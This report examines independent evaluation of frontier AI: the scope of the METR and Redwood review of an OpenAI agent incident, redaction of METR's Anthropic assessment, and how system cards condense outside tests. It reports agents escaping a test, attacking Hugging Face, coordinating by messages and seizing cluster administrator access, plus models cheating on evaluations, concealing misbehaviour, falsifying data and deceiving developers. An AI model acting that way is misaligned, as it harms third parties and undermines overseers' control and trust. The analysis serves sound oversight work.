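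The investigators had the model search all of the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but they did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of the searches. One of these looked for agents evading automated security checks, so the investigators used examples from the smaller August 5 dataset instead. A summary could truthfully have said that the reviewers had "searched 1,300 transcripts for evasion of security monitoring" without disclosing that they had hardly read the results.

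The investigators point out that doing without AI was not realistic. A second reading by another developer's model would have been useful, but OpenAI would have had to allow its confidential transcripts into a rival's system. An openly downloadable model run on OpenAI's own machines might have avoided that problem.

### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It is much shorter than the investigators' report (37 pages against 91, by Forlini's count) but covers far more. The table compares the periods OpenAI describes with what METR and Redwood examined.

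| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI reports | What METR and Redwood examined |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 to June 25 | Agents in training begin leaving each other messages, and an internal team notices in late May | Nothing, as these dates were out of scope |
| June 26 to July 6 | An alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue; an outage follows | In scope, but almost no data |
| July 7 to 13 | Testing resumes and agents attack Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board |
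| July 14 to 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Nothing, as these dates were out of scope |
| July 19 onwards | OpenAI detects the activity, responds and plans fixes | Nothing, as the response was out of scope |

The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI received six drafts of the investigators' report between August 1 and 21, and acknowledges in its technical report that their work informed its analysis. OpenAI also supplied nearly all of the evidence behind both reports. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reports would be.

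Only OpenAI's own account covers its staff's decisions. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and to the agents' message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI concludes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI instead writes "should have", which goes beyond describing a missed opportunity and comes close to admitting fault. METR and Redwood had no mandate to judge which wording was right, because they were examining the agents' conduct and not the company's.

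OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and describes it as one of several experts "retained to assist counsel". The KBR ruling showed that privilege can cover a consultant who works for a company's lawyers, so CrowdStrike's full conclusions may be much harder to obtain than METR's.

The two accounts also differ on motive. In July, OpenAI said the agents were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face. In August, it still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, though further down in the same post it acknowledged that many agents had kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer. Wijk and colleagues put the attempt to understand the scoring software first. The difference is partly one of emphasis, but an agent that copies answers calls for a different remedy from one that already has them and is working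 out how to hide their source.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. The criticism is reasonable for the technical report, but the blog post quotes the agents' reasoning repeatedly. Forlini noticed that OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, a gap that is harder to fill. Wijk and colleagues describe what the instructions required, including that agents use only one specified weakness in each target, which at least establishes that the agents were breaking a stated rule.

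### The dispute over who set the terms

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders and called the three investigators some of the most respected people in their field. They objected that OpenAI, with all its financial and institutional interests, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They accepted that there could be good reasons for a narrow scope, but thought it was wrong for the company whose models had escaped to choose it.

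Patel pointed out that the review's cut-off came before the agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which he thought might be the most worrying event of all. He thought outsiders got to investigate the middle of the story because that part had an outside victim. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on September 9 that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. "Restricted" fairly describes the limits on the review's questions and dates, but it fits the data less well, because OpenAI expanded the data it provided during the first visit and again for the third.

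Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. They write that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming, that the company shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during an unusually busy period, and that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. When they needed to process more text, OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The results were also unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that it did not pick the three investigators for leniency.

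In a footnote, the assessors admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. Assessors rarely put this in writing. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone at OpenAI's suggestion, in addition to the redactions OpenAI had a right to make.

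That admission lets readers separate the parts of the report most exposed to the pressure from those least exposed. A wish to be invited back is unlikely to change the number of attacking agents reported by a factor of ten. It could easily affect which finding comes first, how bluntly a sentence describes a failure, and how warmly the investigators thank their host. The praise for the precedent deserves the most discounting, even if it is sincere.

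Jackson and Ford quote Cotra as writing that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies choosing to bring in investigators or share data. She and the critics therefore disagree less about the system than about how much credit OpenAI deserves for what it did voluntarily.

### What a full investigation would need

METR published its own standard on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers either leading the work or reviewing it closely. Such an investigation would establish what the agents did and why, trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

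METR asks for correspondingly broad access. It says investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search training data for earlier incidents like this one. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without parts of its training data to see which parts produced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early investigations could give the public basic facts sooner.

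By that standard the August review was an early investigation, and it describes its answers as preliminary. The investigators had the interviews and, by the end, nearly complete transcripts for one week. They could not search the training data or run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could not test whether the agents would have gone further. A company could plan for this by keeping a secured copy that investigators can run in isolation.

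### Questions to ask about scope and access

The investigators answered most of the following questions about their own work. Few summaries answer them, but readers can ask them about any commissioned finding.

- What did the company rule out? Exclusions are often more informative than aims, which companies tend to describe broadly. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review named the events under examination but listed no exclusions.
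- Who chose the dates, and does the evidence cover all of them? A period can be in scope without the assessor having seen anything from it, as with late June in this case.
- Who selected the material, and what share of the whole was it? The number of documents or transcripts is no answer unless the assessor also estimated how many were missing.
- Could the assessor question or test whoever acted? For a person this means an interview, and for a model it means running it again.
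- How much did the assessor collect but not read? A deadline can narrow a review as much as its mandate does.
- Whose tools did the analysis, and did they have any part in the events?
- Did the assessor check the company's own account, or did the two merely come out together? OpenAI accurately called the METR and Redwood work an independent investigation of "model alignment issues". A hurried reader could still assume that it vouched for OpenAI's whole report.

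When a summary leaves these questions open, it is safest to read a favourable finding as narrowly as its wording allows. "The reviewers found no further breaches" would then mean that they found none in the files they received, for the dates they covered, in the time they had.

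## Redaction and control over publication

An assessor may not be free to publish its finished work. Developers show assessors unreleased models and internal records on the understanding that some of the material stays secret, and their agreement determines who decides what is published. Two assessors could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence but publish very different reports because they signed different agreements.

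### Four powers over an assessor's text

Before an outside report appears, a company may be able to remove confidential facts, delay publication, comment on drafts or veto the report. These are separate powers, but people often call them all "redaction".

A company's right to remove facts can be broader than it sounds, depending on which facts the agreement covers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". Almost everything an outsider learns inside a company is non-public, so the right covered nearly all of the evidence.

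Delaying a report is easy to defend when it describes a security flaw that engineers have not yet fixed. But delay does more harm in AI than in most industries because findings go out of date quickly. METR's review of the risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026 appeared on November 5, more than three months later. Nothing suggests that Anthropic held it up, since METR's access had ended only a week before publication.

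A company's comments on a draft can correct mistakes, but readers usually can't tell from the published text what the comments changed. METR sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered all four companies, a week before publication. It told them it was giving notice, not asking for their approval, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. An assessor who wants to keep a good relationship with a company may accept broader changes. In their review of the Hugging Face incident, investigators from METR and Redwood changed some of the tone and emphasis at OpenAI's suggestion.

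A veto gives a company the most control over publication, because the assessor can publish only what the company accepts. METR disclosed in the Frontier Risk Report that some of its earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. The four companies in the 2026 exercise had no such right over the joint report, but each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its own non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew because it disliked its private results.

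A broad right to redact can give a company some of the power of a veto. If the company may remove every non-public fact, it can leave a conclusion in the report with little evidence to support it.

### What developers want to keep secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training.

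The first reason covers details like the exact method testers used to get past a safeguard. Readers lose relatively little when such details are removed, because an assessor can still publish that the safeguard failed and how often.

Developers also have to worry about the assessor's security. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents are a good reason to limit what assessors store, but they have less bearing on what assessors should publish.

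Commercial secrets are the hardest case for redaction because a rival would want the same information an assessor needs. To judge how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, an assessor needs to know how strong the unreleased models are, how much computing power went into them, and which parts of the work still delay the rest. A rival that learned which stage of research had sped up most would know where to use its own AI systems.

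Anthropic's argument for secrecy is partly about safety. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and publishing a guide to faster research would work against that. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. Either motive would produce the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell from the published text which one mattered more.

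### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

This problem was most acute in METR's November assessment, which aimed to measure how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

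METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. As usual, METR was unpaid but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

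Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR got more access than it had expected, but that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They stressed that this estimate was very uncertain and that they would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They also guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring.

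Part of the evidence for the headline estimate is public. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its other assumptions.

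The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration comes from that error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than its rivals do, which would make the lower figure a poorer guide to Anthropic's real progress.

METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information, but METR wrote that every redaction important to its conclusions appears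 in the table or in a note in the text.

From the published report and the commentary on it, a reader can work out roughly how much of each conclusion rests on hidden evidence.

| Conclusion | What readers can see | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The trend in test scores, including unreleased models | The other evidence that persuaded METR |
| AI causes most of the acceleration | Staff comments and informal polls | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh rival explanations |
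| Nothing METR saw would stop further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Redaction affects the third conclusion most. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts it among the report's central findings and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot judge how thorough the search behind this null finding was.

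Redaction also changes which kinds of evidence remain. In informal polls on the office messaging system, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The company can publish a poll like that because it gives competitors little help, but it has to redact precise measurements of the training process. A sceptic who finds the published evidence weak may therefore be criticising only the part that was safe to publish.

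Mowshowitz goes further and takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Another expert with the same files might have reached a noticeably different number. The published scores are reasonable grounds for believing that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but much weaker grounds for concluding that its pace has doubled or that AI is responsible for most of the speedup.

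Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it is harder to argue that the team found what it was looking for.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made the work harder to check. His agreement lends the findings some support because he can see the evidence. But Anthropic was seeking investors, and the conclusion suited it in one respect, because faster progress makes its products look more valuable.

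A British parliamentary committee then asked to read the whole report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that he recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy of the report by December 11.

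Byrne's distinction is a good one. The danger that rivals will read a document is a reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason not to show it to someone in confidence. Anthropic could answer that each extra reader makes a leak more likely, but White doesn't make that argument in the letter.

### The Risk Report in public and in private

Outsiders can rarely compare a company's public summary with the private text behind it. METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), made this possible for one claim. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues how dangerous its models are and why it considers the danger acceptable. It shared a private version of its August 2026 report with METR for the review.

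In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim, reporting that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

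The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the test for what the policy calls dramatically accelerated progress. Overall progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible cause. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" would therefore have inferred that Anthropic was safely short of meeting this test. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

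The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, because Anthropic's central estimate was below two and the company thought the truth was probably lower still. But the public version gave a plain "not yet" and omitted how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about which side it was on. An indicator at 1.97 is 1.5% short of two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely, so the result was too close to call.

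Confidentiality does not easily explain the omission. The admission that the factor might exceed two reveals no training method or figure for computing power. Anthropic also had the right to remove it from METR's review in November and evidently left it in. That is to the company's credit, and outsiders could not have made the comparison otherwise. It also suggests that Anthropic could have published the same words in August.

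By early November the company's public position had changed. In its filing for the share sale, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. She concluded from the public text alone that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The August and November figures measure different things, so neither can confirm the other. Benzinga described the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's headline estimate compares the recent improvement in Anthropic's models with the improvement in an earlier period, when the company's researchers already had some help from AI.

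This is also a single comparison, on a claim that METR had reason to single out, so it cannot show how often Anthropic's public wording is firmer than its private wording. But it shows that qualifications can be lost in the company's own document, before any assessor has written something for the company to redact.

### Redaction statements since 2025

METR's first public notes on what companies had removed were short assurances. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts in reply to a question on the forum LessWrong: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. The list lets readers judge whether material of that kind was likely to matter.

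METR took on a larger role in October 2025, when it examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without the redactions, asked for more evidence, and commented on both the argument and the redactions, which it found justified on balance. Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review several times during this process, so the published texts partly reflect their exchange.

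In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for the model Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other material from the company. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. METR also reviewed a newer draft that Anthropic had not yet published, and committed to publishing an updated review if the final text differed in ways that changed its opinion. Without such a commitment, a company could get a favourable review of one draft and then publish a different one.

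The review of May 8, 2026 was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI speeding up research, and METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and badly framed, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

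That report contained no redactions on which Anthropic wanted METR's opinion. METR noted, however, that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including the survey, internal tests and internal monitoring. Anthropic summarised the results without publishing the data, and METR did not review whether leaving the data out was appropriate. A company has no need to redact facts it never put in its report, so a report can omit its main evidence without containing any redactions, and a reader could easily mistake this for openness.

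The Frontier Risk Report states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR was unusually frank about the limits of this assurance. It explained that "important" was a subjective judgement and that companies had cut some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. It set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction because it depends on good relations with developers. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

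Some of those are ordinary editorial choices, such as dropping a claim that is hard to defend. Together, though, they mean that a clean statement can accompany a text milder than the assessor's private view.

METR had previously vouched that nothing important was missing, or at least that the cuts were reasonable. In its November statement, it said that most of its best evidence had been redacted. According to Brinsa, METR also recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The earlier reviews had mostly dealt with redactions in Anthropic's document, while in November the company was redacting METR's own.

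### What readers still take on trust

A redaction statement is good evidence that someone outside the company has read the removed material and was allowed to mention the removal. Even that much would have helped readers of OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review.

The November statement also made METR's other statements more believable. If an assessor wrote "nothing important is missing" whatever had happened, the statement would give readers no information. METR has now shown that it will write the opposite about a company it expects to keep working with, so readers have some reason to believe it when it writes that every important redaction in the companion review is described in the text.

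A statement about redactions can cover only what the assessor saw. If a company refuses a request for a document, the draft has nothing from it to redact, and the statement will not reveal the gap unless the assessor also lists refused requests. To learn what the company withheld, a reader needs a separate account of the assessor's access.

A redaction statement also doesn't show whether the hidden evidence was sound. METR can vouch that it relied on certain files without showing that it read them correctly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access in outside evaluation. Readers can't repeat an analysis of data they aren't allowed to see, but a second assessor could if the developer gave it the same files and let it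 work without seeing the first assessor's conclusions.

An assessor can help readers most by stating how much its conclusion would change if it were based only on the public evidence. "The conclusion depends on redacted material" could mean that the public evidence leaves the question open, or that it supports the same conclusion less strongly. METR came close to this by publishing its range of estimates from test scores, which readers can compare with its overall judgement.

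### Terms for embedded assessors

Developers began to formalise these arrangements in the autumn of 2026, when they took in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company with access close to an employee's. METR set out its approach to transparency on October 14. As applied at Anthropic, the approach allows the company to redact material, but METR keeps the right to disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed.

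Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees would get workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but could still require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

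These terms are better for readers than the approval rights METR once accepted. They also look more generous than the "significant control" over publication that, according to Reuters' sources, both companies sought in negotiations, although nobody has published the drafts. The sources may have been describing an opening position, or the companies may have reduced their demands after Amodei and OpenAI publicly endorsed editorial independence.

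Much still depends on how the companies apply the words "narrow" and "request". "Narrow" is Anthropic's own description of its redactions, and METR's assessment came out three weeks after that announcement with most of its best evidence missing. That work had begun in August, under terms that gave Anthropic a right over any non-public information, so it may not be a fair test of the October terms. OpenAI's right to "request" a delay is harmless if the assessor can refuse, but it is close to a power to delay if refusing would put the assessor's access at risk.

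Both arrangements would be easier to trust if a neutral third party could settle disputes over redactions. That person could read the redacted and unredacted versions and decide whether a passage was really a trade secret without making it public.

The terms also differ between assessors. Anthropic named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and have more limited rights to publish, so a reader can't assume that their reports were published under METR's terms.

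## How system cards report outside evaluations

Many readers learn about an outside test only from the developer's system card and never open the evaluator's own report. The card may cover weeks of the evaluator's work in one paragraph.

### From the test to the card

The developer chooses who evaluates the model and which version they test. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that by default it provides models meant for public release. When a test requires more access, OpenAI may also provide early checkpoints (versions saved before the model is finished), versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).

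The evaluator tests the model for as long as it can and gives OpenAI its findings. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published, results from an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish them. OpenAI says it reviews such publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In its own system card, the company can quote the evaluator, paraphrase it or leave the result out. If the evaluator publishes nothing, readers have no text to compare with the company's version.

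Some outsiders review the developer's methods instead of testing the model. When OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss models, it listed which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others, so readers could see where the company and the reviewers disagreed.

### What a reader needs to know

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, recommends that evaluators state what an evaluation is for and document its metrics, datasets and procedures. Two recent cards show what this means in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out in July for a family of models led by GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. To use an entry on an outside test, a reader needs to know:

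- Which version the evaluator tested. Apollo Research examined a "near-final" Astra, so its results may not hold exactly for the model customers use.
- Whether the safeguards were on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured Astra's abilities with OpenAI's blocking filters switched off. Its scores show what the model can do, but much less about what an ordinary user could get out of it.
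- How long the evaluator had, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's best performance.
- What the evaluator could see. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could read all of Sol's reasoning but not that of the older models, so OpenAI advises caution about some comparisons between them.
- How many attempts the model had. Sol completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 in two of ten. It would have been equally true, but much less useful, to report that both models could do it.
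- What the score should be compared with, such as an earlier model, human experts or a threshold set in advance.
- The full results, including failed and unfinished tests.
- Who wrote the paragraph.

OpenAI's entries supply many of these details, but leaving one out can change how readers interpret a result. Irregular, a security company, tests models on FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges built on real software and hardware. The July card reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. The September card, which compares Astra with Sol, reports that Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15%. The set of challenges had changed, but OpenAI does not explain Sol's new figure. Astra solved 86 of the 226, or 38%, which is about two and a half times Sol's rate in the September card. A reader who remembered Sol's July figure would think Astra's rate was about four times as high.

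Apollo's results are similarly easy to misread. In the July card, a version of GPT-5.5 showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test in 43% of samples. In the September card, the figure for GPT-5.5 is 27.7%, at a stated level of reasoning effort. Both figures may be correct, but a reader cannot treat the difference as a trend.

The way refusals are counted can determine whether a model scores above or below experts. On one of OpenAI's own tests of practical knowledge about biological threats, the expert score was 80%. Astra scored 63% if its refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right ones. OpenAI reports both figures and, to be cautious, relies on the higher one. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its totals, so its scores are not directly comparable with either figure.

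### METR's report and OpenAI's summary of it

Readers can compare the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol directly with the evaluator's own published account. On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. It could not get a robust measurement because Sol cheated so often. On some tasks, Sol added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

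The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

The Decoder noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so METR would have struggled to measure a very capable model even if the model had not cheated.

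OpenAI covers all this in one paragraph of its July card, which it labels as its own summary and links to METR's full report.

| METR's report | OpenAI's paragraph | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The time horizon is not a robust measurement | The same | Kept |
| Sol would not enable fully automated AI research | The same | Kept |
| Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software | The rate was "unusually high" | Softened |
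| Prompts and task wording can also affect cheating | Training for persistence and better instruction following may explain it | Replaced |
| The conclusion about AI research rests on other test scores and the long-term trend | It rests on other test results and incident reports | Altered |
| Three estimates, from 11 hours to more than 270 | No estimates | Dropped |
| Sol also concealed misbehaviour | No mention | Dropped |
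| OpenAI's ability to detect misbehaviour is reassuring | No mention | Dropped |
| Much less visible misbehaviour in later models could be a bad sign | No mention | Dropped |
| OpenAI had to approve the report, which is not formal oversight | No mention | Dropped |

OpenAI kept the most important finding but cut both unflattering material and METR's praise for OpenAI's monitoring. That praise soon looked too generous. METR published it on June 26, the same day that, by OpenAI's later account, a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems. METR had based its view partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared.

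Some of the other changes make the paragraph less useful. "Not robust" could describe an error of an hour or two, but METR's estimates differed by a factor of more than twenty. OpenAI also puts its own explanation for the cheating in the middle of what it presents as a summary of METR's work, though a careful reader can tell whose view it is from the words "We believe".

The change in the evidence for METR's conclusion is harder to notice. METR discussed the incident reports when it considered whether OpenAI would detect dangerous behaviour. OpenAI cites them in support of a conclusion about how capable Sol is at AI research, so that conclusion appears to rest on broader evidence than METR cited for it.

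METR had written that if later models misbehaved much less, it might worry more, because they could have learned to evade detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI launched Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra took 53% fewer serious misaligned actions than Sol in a simulation of work inside the company. It also reported that Astra was much better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When OpenAI checked the cases where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the drop was about as large. That check helps, but it cannot rule out awareness that a model does not write down. Readers of the July card would have found METR's reason for caution only by following the link.

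The July card's missing note on approval matters for a similar reason. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the company's review was for confidentiality, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. But METR also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Someone who read only the July card could easily mistake the evaluation for that kind of oversight.

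### Outside work without published findings

Sometimes a system card mentions an outside review but not its findings. In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it showed its scenarios for biological and chemical attacks to "select trusted third parties for feedback and validation". It does not name the reviewers or report their conclusions, so readers can't tell whether they approved the scenarios or found serious gaps. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the scenarios secret, because they could help attackers, but it could have disclosed whether the reviewers thought they were adequate without revealing the scenarios themselves.

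Naming the outside evaluator does not always help readers judge a finding. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model remains well below its human engineers at AI research and is improving at the expected rate. The summary at the front adds that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". This is weak support, because an easy or inconclusive test can be consistent with both a conclusion and its opposite. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's published model evaluations, and there is no separate report on either model that readers could use to check the claim.

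An outside evaluation can also disappear between one card and the next, and only a reader who remembers the earlier card would notice. OpenAI's July card included METR's work in its section on AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. The same section of the September card relies only on OpenAI's own tests to conclude that Astra falls below the "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI does not explain the change. METR may have been too busy with the Hugging Face review, or OpenAI may not have asked.

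Other findings are in the card but missing from its seven-point opening summary. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, writing malicious code and inventing identities to deceive their developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI reports these results in detail, along with AISI's doubts about whether Astra knew the targets were simulated. The summary does say that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The AISI results don't contradict that claim, because the AISI entry does not compare the two models on this test.

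A system card can also change after launch. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability. It later corrected some health scores. The company recorded these changes in a dated log, but anyone who relied on launch-day coverage would have missed them.

### Short testing windows

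Evaluators have complained for years about having too little time. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it noted that the testing was done in a relatively short time with only simple agent software, and that more effort might have gotten better performance from the model.

The problem remained a year later. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed this, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. Because AISI's finding applied to an earlier version of the safeguards, the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance about the version it released.

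Apollo had three days to test Astra in the summer of 2026, and on only two of those days it had high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, Astra often showed that it suspected a test, and Apollo concluded that, with so little time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. AISI also ran short of time and did not finish testing how well monitors could catch Astra when it worked as an agent. OpenAI published both caveats, and readers should give them at least as much weight as the scores.

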